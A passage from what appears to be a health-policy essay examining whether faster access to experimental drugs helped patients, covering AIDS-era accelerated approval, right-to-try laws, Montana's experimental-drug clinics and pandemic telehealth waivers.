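Accelerated approval goes further by letting the company sell the drug. Kessler (1994), in *IOM 25th Anniversary Lecture*, explained the rules he had issued as FDA commissioner in December 1992. The company first shows in controlled trials that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The FDA then approves the drug on condition that a confirmatory trial tests whether patients live longer or stay well longer. If the company does not show such a benefit in good time, the FDA can withdraw its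 approval.

For AIDS drugs, the surrogate endpoint was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. A healthy adult has about 500 to 1,500 of them per cubic millimetre of blood, and someone with fewer than 200 is in danger from infections that healthy people fight off.

The FDA tried this approach on ddI before writing the rules. Bristol-Myers applied in April 1991 with early studies of 170 adults and 98 children, none of which could show that the drug worked. The agency therefore took an early look at an ongoing trial that had randomly assigned long-term AZT patients to stay on AZT or switch to ddI. After eight weeks, the CD4 count had risen by about 15 cells in the ddI group and was still falling in the AZT group. The FDA approved ddI in October. The following April, the full results showed that patients who switched did modestly better and that a lower, safer dose was enough.

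Padamsee (2018), in *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, credits the activists with speeding up drug approval by two or more years. That is plausible for ddI, but most of the time saved came from the FDA reviewing the drug in six months instead of the usual three years or so. Relying on CD4 counts saved about another six months, the time between the approval and the full results.

Hoffmann-La Roche's ddC had a worse start. Its reputation came from a study of 56 patients who took it with AZT, described in *Impure Science*, Epstein's (1996) history of AIDS research. CD4 counts rose by about 120 cells on average at the higher doses, far more than other drugs had achieved in patients so ill. But the study was meant only to find a safe dose, and it had no control group.

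Patients took ddC without waiting for a larger trial. Roche resisted a parallel track for a long time and then ran a restrictive one, so underground chemists made the drug from common ingredients. By late 1991 perhaps 10,000 people were taking it. When the FDA tested some of the underground pills, it found that they contained anywhere from no ddC to ten times the recommended dose, which was enough to cause permanent nerve damage. This was the kind of unchecked substitute Mulligan had in mind.

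Mark Harrington sat on the FDA panel that considered ddC in April 1992. He saw no evidence that it was safe or effective and voted for it anyway, because patients had so little else. The one solid trial had found twice as many deaths in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, and Roche promised further studies. In 1993 a federal trial found that the combination worked no better than AZT alone in patients who had already taken AZT. Thomas (1994) reported in *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* that by the autumn of 1994 Roche had sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of ddC and had not done the studies.

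Bristol-Myers behaved better with its next drug, d4T. It gave the drug to 27,000 people through the parallel track, compared two doses among them and found the lower one safer. When the FDA considered accelerated approval in May 1994, Gonsalves, by then on the panel, warned that the confirmatory trial was too small to show whether d4T was better than AZT. The FDA approved it anyway. Cox, another activist, reported from a hearing in November 1995 that the trial found no statistically significant difference. The panel still recommended full approval for patients whom AZT no longer helped.

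### Why cell counts misled

In 1993 British and French researchers published the results of Concorde, a trial in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Half took AZT at once and the others waited until they needed it. Those who started early had higher CD4 counts, but they did not stay healthy longer or live longer. Concorde undermined the case for early AZT, which many doctors had been prescribing, and the idea that any drug that raises CD4 counts must help.

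Activists later showed Kessler a statistician's review of 16 randomized trials of AZT and similar drugs. CD4 counts and survival had risen together in only two of them, and overall the counts predicted the outcome about as well as a coin toss.

A drug can improve a surrogate endpoint and still not help the patient, either because it has other effects or because the improvement soon fades. Kessler gave the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Doctors prescribed them after heart attacks because patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, but a large trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

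Relying on a surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a drug that works. Researchers expected gamma interferon to help children with a rare immune disorder by changing two laboratory measurements. Neither measurement changed, but the trial continued, and after a year the children on the drug clearly had fewer serious infections.

### The dispute over saquinavir

Harrington, Gonsalves and others had left ACT UP in 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which concentrated on research. In 1994 they turned to Roche's new drug saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor. Protease inhibitors block a different HIV enzyme than AZT does. In Roche's 24-week trial of 302 patients, 63% of those who took saquinavir with AZT and ddC had a CD4 rise of at least 25 cells or 25%, compared with 33% of those on AZT and ddC alone. The researchers warned that the trial was too small and short to show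 whether the drug helped patients live longer.

*Letter to David Kessler, US FDA* (1994), sent on 16 June by Treatment Action Group and three allied groups, urged Kessler not to invite Roche to apply for accelerated approval of saquinavir until everyone had discussed the evidence. The groups argued that too few people had taken the drug for long enough and that Roche's planned follow-up trials were too weak. They also feared that if saquinavir was approved on such thin data, makers of other protease inhibitors would expect the same treatment, and researchers would have to compare later drugs with one that nobody had shown to work.

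TAG wanted a trial with about 18,000 patients, half on saquinavir and half on a placebo. All of them could also take any of the older drugs, and the sickest patients would get saquinavir outside the trial. The trial would measure illness and death, and it would be large enough to detect even a moderate benefit. Peter Staley of TAG gave a further reason in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. He wrote that patients at public clinics in New York, Newark and Miami hardly ever got combinations of drugs, because doctors did not bother with them unless a well-informed patient insisted. Without proof that the drugs worked, he argued, early approval mainly helped people like himself, a white gay man with a personal doctor.

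Other activists were furious. More than 50 organisations joined to defend accelerated approval, and an unsigned leaflet called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". But some of the objections were serious. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a treatment information group in San Francisco, feared that officials would use questions about how best to take a drug as an excuse to slow every approval. Others pointed out that the sickest patients could not wait. POZ's *Protease Inhibited* quotes Steve Visscher, who had used up the older drugs and improved on saquinavir: "I could be dead waiting for it." Critics also argued that a powerful drug would show its effect in a small trial, so a giant trial would mostly help researchers measure weak drugs.

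Staley answered that patients might have only weak drugs for another ten years. Most AIDS trials had been too small to detect a drug less than 50% better than AZT, so they could have missed several moderate benefits that together added up to a good treatment. The worry was reasonable in 1994, because every HIV drug until then had been disappointing.

Accounts differ on whether the letter delayed saquinavir. Staley wrote that the FDA had already told Roche it was applying too early, while Harrington thinks TAG's intervention was part of the reason for the delay. Harrington also admits that TAG should have consulted other activists first. Most of the detailed accounts come from TAG members, but journalists confirm their main complaint. Time reported in September 1994 that companies had delayed the follow-up studies of both ddC and d4T and that nobody knew whether the drugs were worth the risk.

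### Larger trials and a drug that worked

The two sides made peace by campaigning together. According to POZ's *Kissy Kissy*, TAG, ACT UP and Project Inform all signed a petition asking Roche to supply saquinavir to patients outside its trials. Harrington's *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (1995) lists TAG's conditions for supporting early approval of a protease inhibitor: the company had to have confirmatory trials well under way, favourable changes in both CD4 counts and the amount of virus, acceptable safety data and a programme for patients outside the trials.

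Roche applied for approval of saquinavir in August 1995, and TAG supported the application. The FDA approved the drug in December after only 97 days (FDA 1995). It was weak at the approved dose because the body absorbed no more than 4% of it. In one study, half of the patients taking a drug combination that included saquinavir had resistant virus within a year.

Meanwhile, companies had agreed to run better trials. Roche doubled one of its main trials from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in about 1,100 people with advanced AIDS, using a design that Cox had proposed. Patients could take whichever older drugs they chose, and Abbott randomly assigned half to ritonavir and half to a placebo. In February 1996, Abbott announced that ritonavir had cut deaths by half over six months. The FDA gave the drug full approval almost at once.

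Delaney's side was right that a powerful drug would not need a trial of 18,000 patients. But Abbott's trial produced a clear result because it had a control group and counted illnesses and deaths, as TAG had demanded. Three-drug treatment soon became standard. It cost more than $12,000 a year, according to newspaper reports reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes.

Harrington believes that if saquinavir had come out in 1994, thousands of patients would have developed resistance and lost the benefit of the stronger drugs that followed. That is plausible, but when the FDA approved saquinavir, scientists were still arguing about whether resistance to it carried over to other protease inhibitors. A year's delay also did harm. More than 50,000 Americans died of AIDS in 1995, and in May 1996 Roche reported that even saquinavir, combined with an older drug, prolonged survival in patients with advanced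 disease. Nobody can say whether the harm from delay outweighed the benefit of preventing resistance.

### How the five conditions apply

Ritonavir worked, ddI helped modestly, and ddC did not help the patients who most needed it. Activists could not know in advance which drugs would work, so the trials mattered a great deal.

In 1989, the approval rule kept ddI from patients who could no longer take AZT, even though Bristol-Myers was willing to supply it. But most patients were still waiting for a good drug, and the approval of ddC did not give them one.

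Early access went mainly to people who already had good care. Kessler said that 85% of those who received d4T before approval were white, and that tens of thousands of people had no private doctor who could get them into an early-access programme. Activists from the rural South told him that the nearest doctor willing to prescribe experimental drugs was a day's journey away. Black and Latino patients made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but only 20% of participants in the main federal trials. Approval could help people the parallel track did not reach, since any doctor can prescribe an approved drug.

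Adults with a fatal disease could reasonably accept the risk of nerve damage or of pancreatitis, which killed a few patients on the drug ddI. Drug resistance is harder to accept because it can't be undone. Future patients are also harmed if selling a drug early prevents researchers from finding out how to use it, and nobody can consent on their behalf.

Activists had also devised a less restrictive rule, the parallel track, under which tens of thousands of people received ddI while the trials continued. The AIDS case therefore supports the access argument against the rules of 1988, but not against requiring proof from trials.

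### What happened to accelerated approval

Accelerated approval soon went mainly to cancer drugs. By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted it 278 times, according to a 2022 report by the health department's inspector general. Companies had not finished the confirmatory trials for 104 of these approvals, and 35 of the 104 had trials past their planned completion dates.

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. Later trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to full approval, often because the drug delayed tumour growth, which is itself a surrogate endpoint. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided after more than five years.

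A good rule for deadly diseases would also let through some drugs that fail. If one in ten candidate drugs works and a false approval does a tenth as much harm as a false rejection, as in the calculation above, about a third of the drugs approved under the best possible standard would be useless. More than half of the cancer drugs lacked proof of benefit, but some of them may work, since patients in a control group often switch to the new drug, which makes a benefit harder to detect. Patients and doctors often waited many years to learn whether a drug worked, but the record does not show that early approval of cancer drugs was a mistake.

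Withdrawing a failed drug can also take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but its maker fought the agency over withdrawing it, and pregnant women kept taking the drug until it left the market in 2023.

The best-known dispute is about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they looked like failures. It then reanalyzed the data and found that patients on a high dose had declined 22% more slowly in one trial and no more slowly in the other. None of the 11 outside experts on the FDA's panel accepted the better trial as sufficient evidence, and about a third of patients on the high dose had developed brain swelling. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients'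 brains. Biogen had until 2030 to confirm the benefit. It initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug.

Three of the experts resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, refused to pay for the drug outside trials, so price and insurance replaced the FDA as the main limit on access. Few patients took it. Biogen discontinued it in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit, leaving it unclear whether the drug worked.

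The evidence was better for a similar drug, lecanemab. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in January 2023, again because it removed amyloid, but by then its maker had already finished a large trial. Patients on lecanemab had declined 27% more slowly over 18 months, a difference of about half a point on an 18-point scale, and the FDA granted full approval in July. Many doctors doubt that patients would notice so small a difference.

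In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies must now report on progress every six months, and the FDA can withdraw a failed drug more quickly. In September 1994 TAG had asked for trials to be under way at the time of approval. If the FDA had held and used this power in 1992, Roche would have had to start its ddC studies before selling the drug.

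The new law leaves open what the FDA should do when a trial fails narrowly or the evidence is unusual. In November 2025 Sarepta reported that the confirmatory trial of two of its drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had missed its main goal. Both drugs had been on sale for more than four years, and Sarepta said it would seek full approval anyway. The same month uniQure, which is developing a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, said the FDA no longer considered a comparison with records of untreated patients good enough to support approval. Its best result came from only a dozen patients, who had declined much more slowly than the untreated patients. Huntington's is the disease over which Cover accused the agency of breaking its word.

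### Who speaks for ACT UP?

In The Nation, Gonsalves accuses some patient groups of repeating ACT UP's demand for quick access while forgetting its demand for answers, sometimes in collusion with drug companies. His examples include the Alzheimer's Association's campaign for aducanumab and powerful patient groups' support for the Promising Pathways Act. That bill would let companies sell drugs without even the evidence that accelerated approval requires, and give them up to eight years to supply data, which could come from patient registries. He also regrets that ACT UP's early slogan, "the FDA is killing us," was so useful to people who already wanted weaker rules.

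The Alzheimer's Association defended the approval of aducanumab in 2021 by arguing that the first drug of a new kind attracts investment and leads to better ones. Later events do not settle whether this is right. Lecanemab did follow, but its large trial had begun two years before the FDA approved aducanumab. Similarly, the HIV drug ritonavir followed saquinavir within three months because Abbott had already been testing it. Patient groups have a stronger argument in Visscher's point that people with a fatal disease may die before the trial ends. Gonsalves, who has HIV himself, accepts that point. Not all patient groups want weaker rules. The National Organization for Rare Disorders opposed the Promising Pathways Act because it would expose patients to unsafe and ineffective medicines.

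Gonsalves proposes instead bringing back large parallel-track programmes, with free drugs for patients who cannot join a trial and approval only when the results are in. He argues that approval is the only reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials, and Roche's conduct over ddC supports him. The weak point of his proposal is the expense, which worried even Bristol-Myers, a large company giving away pills. A small company with a gene therapy could not afford to treat thousands of people for free, so a new parallel track for such treatments would need public money.

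## Did right-to-try laws give dying patients new drugs?

Right-to-try laws let a patient with a life-threatening illness ask a company for an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. By the end of May 2018, Congress and about 40 states had passed one. Unlike a new parallel track, these laws cost the government almost nothing. Very few patients seem to have got a drug through them. The FDA was already allowing about 99% of the requests that reached it. Companies can still refuse, and the laws gave them little new reason to agree.

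### Laetrile and the Abigail Alliance

The idea that dying patients have a right to unapproved drugs first won wide political support over laetrile, an apricot-kernel derivative that sellers promoted as a cancer cure in the 1960s and 1970s. The FDA refused to approve it, and 27 states tried to legalise it, according to a 2025 talk by Christopher Robertson, a law professor at Boston University, reported by the Center for Biosimilars. State laws could not lift the federal ban on shipping laetrile across state lines, so cancer patients and their spouses sued the federal government. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that Congress had made no exception for the dying and that a drug can be unsafe even for them if its dangers outweigh any chance of benefit.

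The National Cancer Institute then paid for a trial, whose doctors reported in 1982 that laetrile had cured none of the 178 patients who took it and that several had dangerous levels of cyanide in their blood. Patients who couldn't get laetrile had lost nothing, and anyone who took it instead of a real treatment may have been much worse off. Robertson traces the FDA's formal expanded access rules to this episode.

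The next court case involved more promising drugs. Abigail Burroughs, a student with cancer, tried and failed to get an experimental drug and died in 2001. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which argued that the Constitution gives terminally ill patients a right to drugs that have passed phase 1, the small first trials of dose and safety. In 2006 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington largely agreed, by two votes to one. The full court overruled the panel in 2007, partly because American governments had regulated drugs since the 1700s, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2008. A victory would have stopped the FDA from blocking access when a company was willing to provide a drug, but it would not have required companies to provide one.

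### The Goldwater Institute's campaign

After the courts refused, the Goldwater Institute, a free-market group in Arizona, turned to state legislatures. It wrote a model bill that allowed access after phase 1, as the Abigail Alliance had wanted, and Colorado passed the first version in 2014. Such laws existed in 33 states by January 2017 and 40 by the spring of 2018, according to *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (Bodie 2021), written for Congress.

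The campaign relied on the stories of individual patients, and one of the best known involved a company's refusal to provide a drug. In March 2014 Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer, had an infection after a bone marrow transplant, and no approved drug could treat it. His doctors wanted an experimental antiviral from a small company, Chimerix. The FDA could have allowed it, but Chimerix said no. Its chief executive defended the decision on access grounds too, arguing that the company would have to treat all such patients alike and that doing so would slow an approval that could help hundreds or thousands of others. After a public outcry Chimerix gave Josh the drug in a small new trial, and he recovered enough to go home.

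Congress named its bill after four people affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy or ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote, the House by 250 to 169, and President Trump signed it on 30 May 2018.

### What the 2018 Act removed

The Right to Try Act covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial of the drug they want. Patients already had expanded access through the FDA. The table compares the two routes for a patient whose doctor supports the request.

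| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who else must agree | The company, the FDA and an ethics reviewer | The company |
| Earliest stage of testing | During phase 1 | After phase 1, with further testing or an application under way |
| What the patient must be told | Federal rules set this out | The Act requires written consent but does not define it |
| Serious, unexpected side effects | The company reports them promptly | The company reports them once a year |
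| What the company may charge | Its direct costs | Its direct costs |
| Whether the company may refuse | Yes | Yes |

The Act also shields companies from lawsuits, including those over refusing to provide a drug, and protects doctors unless they are grossly negligent or worse. It mostly bars the FDA from counting a bad outcome against a drug when later deciding whether to approve it. Insurers do not have to pay for the drug, the hospital stay or the treatment of side effects, so the patient may have to.

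Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, wanted the law to cover only terminal illness. The Act's term, "life-threatening," can also describe diabetes or heart disease, which people live with for decades. The senators who drafted the Act wrote into it that it could not create a treatment where none exists.

### How many drugs, and how many patients

Companies must tell the FDA each year how many patients they treated under the Act, but the FDA is only required to publish the number of drugs. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs from May 2018 to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The total is 21, or fewer if a company supplied the same drug in more than one period. As of June 2026, the published figures ended in 2024.

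President Trump has repeatedly said the law saved thousands of lives. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) reports that the White House supplied no evidence when FactCheck.org asked for it. The Goldwater Institute said privacy laws prevent it from tracking patients. To save even 2,000 people, 21 drugs would have to save about 95 each, and most were still in trials testing whether they worked. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only "a handful of reported cases".

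Expanded access is used far more often than right to try. In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA allowed 17,806 of 17,964 requests for single patients, refusing about 32 a year. An FDA official told the Senate in 2016 that the agency usually granted emergency requests immediately over the phone and processed the others in a median of four days. In a survey of 238 community oncologists, cancer doctors who mostly work outside large research hospitals, 46% had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14% through right to try. That 14% is about 33 doctors, and some of their attempts may have ended in refusal.

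The 99% approval rate that critics of the Act rely heavily on excludes every patient whose doctor gave up on the paperwork. It also excludes every patient whom a company turned down, since a doctor needs the company's agreement before the FDA will allow a request. Nobody knows how many such patients there are, because companies don't have to report how many requests they get. The Act itself is a better test of whether FDA permission was the main thing keeping drugs from dying patients. If it was, many more companies should have supplied drugs once they no longer needed permission.

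### Why companies say no

A company with a drug in early trials has often made only enough for those trials, and it doesn't invest in large-scale production until approval looks likely. Small companies also have few staff to spare. In a directory run by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that works with the FDA, Sagimet says it refuses early access to its experimental drugs because of the balance of risk and benefit outside a trial and the need to keep its trials supplied. 4SC, also in the directory, turns down every request and sends patients to its trials. The Act does nothing about supply or staff, and because a company can charge only its direct costs, it can't earn a profit to pay for more of either.

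Companies also worry that very sick patients will do badly on the drug and make it look dangerous. The FDA says it knows of no case in which side effects seen under expanded access prevented an approval, and it has sometimes used such data in a drug's favour, but some companies remain worried. The Act limits the FDA's use of bad outcomes to ease this worry, but the agency can still consider those outcomes if it judges them critical to assessing the drug's safety.

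Large companies also have reason to stay with the FDA. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University group on early access, told FactCheck.org that a company hoping to sell its drug through the FDA gains nothing by going around the agency. The FDA also sees confidential results from other trials and can correct a dose before a patient takes it, which is why Johnson & Johnson insists on FDA oversight. In a 2019 survey by Congress's auditors, 19 of 29 companies said they would consider requests from individual patients, but 13 of the 19 required a regulator to review them, a step that right-to-try laws remove.

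### What supporters say now

Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute who backed the Act, now agrees with critics that it has failed. In *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can’t They Use It?* (2026), he notes that in 2019 companies were still refusing to treat an ALS patient whose name is in the law. But he thinks the campaign helped indirectly, by making patients aware of expanded access and pushing the FDA to simplify it.

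The timing suggests that the public campaign for right-to-try, and perhaps the state laws, led the FDA to shorten its form for requesting unapproved drugs. In February 2015, nine months after Colorado passed its law, the FDA proposed a form that it expected doctors to complete in 45 minutes instead of eight hours. It adopted the form in 2016, two years before the federal Act, so the Act does not explain the change. From 2017, a single member of an ethics board could approve a request instead of the full board, and in 2019 the FDA opened an office to help cancer doctors apply.

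Requests for single patients rose from about 1,200 a year in 2010–2015 to about 3,600 a year in 2019–2023. The pandemic probably caused part of that rise, because doctors sought experimental COVID treatments this way. Still, if the campaign led to even a few hundred extra requests a year, it helped many more patients than the Act seems to have helped directly.

Singer also argues that the Act left the FDA with too much power. A company still needs the agency's approval to reach the wider market, so it avoids anything that might upset the agency. The FDA can therefore limit access without refusing anyone. His example is RP1, a treatment for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer. In April 2026 the FDA declined to approve it, citing weak evidence and flaws in the trial, although many cancer doctors found the results encouraging. Singer would let independent organisations, public or private, judge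 new drugs and publish their findings, and leave the decision to patients and doctors.

Singer is probably right that fear of the FDA puts some companies off, and his proposal would deal with that fear. But those organisations would need trial results to judge, and a company that can already sell its drug has less reason to pay for trials. Roche sold ddC for two years without doing the studies it had promised, even though the FDA could have withdrawn the drug. He also accepts that companies should stay free to refuse, so patients would still depend on supply and price.

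### Judging the Act by the five conditions

The Act fails most clearly on the second condition, because the need for FDA permission was rarely what kept patients from getting a drug. Some of the roughly 32 patients the FDA refused each year might have benefited, and so might an unknown number whose doctors found the process daunting. For most other patients, the obstacle was a company's refusal, a lack of supply, or the absence of any promising drug.

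Its record on the other conditions is mixed. A drug that has only passed phase 1 may well not work. Nobody can say whether poor patients got any of the 21 drugs, but a law that leaves the whole bill to patients doesn't favour them. The case is strongest on the fourth condition, since a dying adult who understands the odds is mostly risking their own remaining time. The vague consent rule and the inclusion of people who could live for decades on existing treatment weaken that case.

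Expanded access is the milder rule referred to in the fifth condition. It offers nearly the same drugs, often earlier, with someone checking the dose and a prompt report if something goes wrong. Under the Act, researchers miss much of what they could learn. The FDA did not use patients' results in deciding whether to approve any of the 21 drugs on its list, and no company asked it to.

### Laws for treatments made for one patient

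Supporters have since written a second model law, for treatments that doctors design around a single patient's genes. The Goldwater Institute's *Oklahoma Signs Right to Try 2.0 Into Law* (2026) reports that 18 states had passed it by May 2026. Texas did so in 2025, which Tuccille welcomed in *Right To Try Chalks Up Another Win* (2025). New Hampshire followed that August, according to the City of Rochester's *Governor Ayotte Signs Law Expanding Right to Try in New Hampshire* (2025).

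The argument for these laws is better than the one for the 2018 Act. The Act requires a finished phase 1 trial, and no one can run an ordinary series of trials on a drug meant for one person. The institute also notes that 95% of rare diseases have no approved treatment. *Statement on the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments* (Lopez, 2026), testimony to Kentucky legislators, begins with Keira Riley, a baby whose family had to take her abroad to treat metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nervous system. Such families have a real grievance, because European regulators approved a gene therapy for the disease in 2020 but the FDA did not until 2024. But researchers had tested that therapy in trials with several dozen children, so the delay was ordinary drug lag rather than a problem specific to one-patient treatments.

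The best-known treatment made for one patient went through the FDA. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia designed a gene-editing therapy for a baby with a rare and often fatal metabolic disorder, and the agency allowed its use within a week under expanded access. A large team of academic and company scientists took about six months to make the therapy. Few hospitals can make such a treatment, and no state law will pay for one.

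In June 2026 Senator Ron Johnson and Representative Andy Biggs, both Republicans, introduced a federal version. The FDA had published draft guidance in February on how developers of such therapies could win approval by showing a "plausible mechanism". The sponsors object that the agency can withdraw guidance at any time and that guidance gives patients no enforceable rights (Rossmann 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). That is true, but their bill would not give patients a right to treatment either. *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (Office of Sen. Ron Johnson 2026) describes the bill as voluntary for everyone involved, so a laboratory could still refuse.

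### Montana lets companies set the price

Montana has gone much further than other states. A 2023 law opened experimental drugs to patients who aren't dying, and the Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) created licensed clinics to provide them. A patient needs a recommendation from a doctor or other qualified provider, must have considered the approved treatments and must give consent. The drug must have passed a phase 1 trial, which can include as few as ten healthy people. The law firm Goodwin (2026) thinks Montana may be testing whether states can take over part of the FDA's role in controlling access to new drugs.

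A review board, rather than the FDA, decides which drugs the clinics may offer. Hamzelou (2026), in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*, reports that a company pays $12,500 to apply. The first board has five members, including a cancer doctor and an ethicist known for defending self-medication. A company in Niklas Anzinger's Infinita group, which promotes research into longer life, runs the board and pays its members out of the fees. Anzinger says their decisions are independent. But other groups may set up rival boards, and under draft rules described by the law firm Duane Morris, each clinic sets up or hires its own, so a board that often rejects drugs could lose customers.

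Montana lets companies charge what they like, so its law is also a test of whether the ban on profit was what held them back. The early signs are mixed. Two companies had applied by the end of July, with drugs for nerve pain and hearing loss, and by 8 September the state had approved its first drug, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). Anzinger expected ten or more applications within a year. But the head of the French company Ceres Brain Therapeutics told MIT Technology Review that he would not apply for now, because an accident in Montana might damage his company's standing with the FDA. Supporters writing in Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) take that fear seriously, and want the FDA to promise not to act against state programmes and to accept their data. As with laetrile, a state can make a drug legal under its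 own law, but the FDA still controls the national market.

Some of the companies may well supply useful data. Stanley Kim, whose company WinSanTor applied with the nerve drug, plans to sell it at cost, collect results from buyers and continue the drug's ordinary trials. But the buyers' results will have no control group for comparison, and nerve pain often varies on its own, so they will be much harder to interpret than trial results.

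Patients who can't pay have little chance of getting the treatments. Insurers don't have to cover them, and the French executive said he would prefer to charge a market price. The median price of new drugs for rare diseases in recent years was $218,872. Clinics must spend 2% of their net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or contribute that amount to a fund that helps residents buy health insurance. A clinic with a profit of $1 million would owe $20,000, less than a tenth of that median price.

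## Did telehealth waivers reach people who had the least care?

Telehealth, meaning care by video or phone, is a better test of the access argument than right to try. In March 2020 the US government lifted its main restrictions on telehealth for almost everyone, and doctors, unlike the makers of experimental drugs, were ready to provide it. These waivers let many poor patients keep seeing a doctor, often by phone. People with opioid addiction who started treatment remotely stayed in it slightly longer than those who started in person. But there is little evidence that the waivers brought treatment to people who had none. A California company also used them to sell stimulants to thousands of people its clinicians had barely examined.

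### The rules before 2020

Ryan Haight was 18 when he died of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller he had got from an online pharmacy. The doctor who prescribed it had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act, which made it illegal to prescribe controlled substances over the internet without having examined the patient in person at least once. Federal law restricts these drugs because people abuse them, and sorts them into five schedules. Schedule II holds the riskiest drugs that doctors may prescribe, including stimulants such as Adderall. Buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, is in Schedule III, and the anxiety drug Xanax is in Schedule IV.

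The Act allowed seven exceptions for telemedicine. The most promising was a special registration that would let approved prescribers treat patients they had never met. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled substances, had to write the rules for it and took 18 years. So until 2020, most patients who could not reach a prescriber in person had no legal way to start taking these drugs, though Congress had planned to give them one.

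With some exceptions, Medicare covered a remote visit only if the patient was in a rural area and had travelled to a clinic or hospital for it. Other patients had to pay for a remote visit themselves or go without one. Congress had already removed these limits for addiction treatment in 2019. Some state medical boards, which doctors dominate, had also used safety rules to hold back telehealth companies.

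### What the government lifted, and for how long

In March 2020 the DEA let doctors prescribe controlled drugs by video without first examining the patient in person, and start patients on buprenorphine by phone. Medicare began paying for telehealth visits with patients at home anywhere in the country, and for some phone calls. The federal health department counted about 840,000 Medicare telehealth visits in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020.

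| Rule before the pandemic | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A prescriber must examine a patient in person before prescribing a controlled drug online | Lifted until 15 August 2027, after which prescribers need a special registration or a pending application for one |
| The same rule, for buprenorphine | Permanently relaxed: a prescriber may start treatment by phone and supply the first six months |
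| Medicare pays only for patients in rural areas who go to a clinic | Lifted until 31 December 2027, and permanently for mental health care |
| Medicare pays for video but not phone visits | Relaxed for some services until 31 December 2027 |

Congress has renewed the Medicare waivers for short periods, and twice let them run out. They lapsed during the government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025. The law that ended the shutdown on 12 November revived them only until 30 January 2026, as K&L Gates' *Climbing back up the telehealth cliff* explains. They lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended them to the end of 2027 and backdated the payments. The American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities* advises practices to review their plans before the 2027 deadline, since they may have to provide remote visits without payment. A clinic has little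 reason to hire staff or buy equipment for a service that Medicare may stop covering, and clinics with little money can least afford the risk.

Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2024 that Medicare patients of hospital groups that used a lot of telehealth had about 2% more visits than patients of groups that used little, and their care cost about 1.6% more. They also took their diabetes and cholesterol medicines more regularly. Telehealth therefore added some care as well as replacing trips to the doctor, though the comparison does not show which patients got the extra visits.

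### Did more people get treatment for opioid addiction?

Buprenorphine is an opioid, but it relieves craving and withdrawal with much less risk of overdose. People with opioid addiction die about half as often while taking it as when they are off it. It is therefore much more likely to help patients than ddC or laetrile were, and the remaining question is whether the examination rule kept people from getting it.

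In *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2022, Christopher Jones of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and colleagues compared two groups of Medicare patients with opioid addiction, one followed before the pandemic and the other during it. The groups totaled 175,778 people. In the first group, 0.6% had used telehealth for their addiction, compared with 19.6% in the second. Within the second group, patients who used telehealth were more likely to stay on medication, and their odds of an overdose that needed medical treatment were about a third lower. In a 2023 follow-up using death records, the same team found that telehealth users also had 33% lower odds of a fatal overdose.

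The true benefit is probably smaller than the measured one. Patients who keep a remote appointment tend to have a working phone, somewhere to live and some determination to recover, all of which protect them whether or not they use telehealth. Timing can also bias the comparison, because a patient who dies in the first month has had little chance to use telehealth and is likely to be counted in the group that did not use it.

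Overdoses needing treatment were about as common in the pandemic group (18.5%) as in the earlier one (18.4%), which is also less encouraging than the comparison within the pandemic group. If telehealth had prevented more than a quarter of overdoses among the fifth of patients who used it, the overall rate should have fallen by about one percentage point. But the national rise in overdoses in 2020 could have offset a fall of that size, so the totals don't rule out a benefit.

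The share of patients who received any medication for their addiction rose only from 10.8% to 12.6%. Seven out of eight still got none, even though the government had lifted the examination rule and Medicare paid for remote treatment. These patients had already sought care for addiction, so the studies can't show whether the waivers reached people who never had.

In a 2023 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Lindsey Hammerslag of the University of Kentucky and colleagues compared Medicaid patients in Kentucky and Ohio who started buprenorphine remotely with others who started in person. Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

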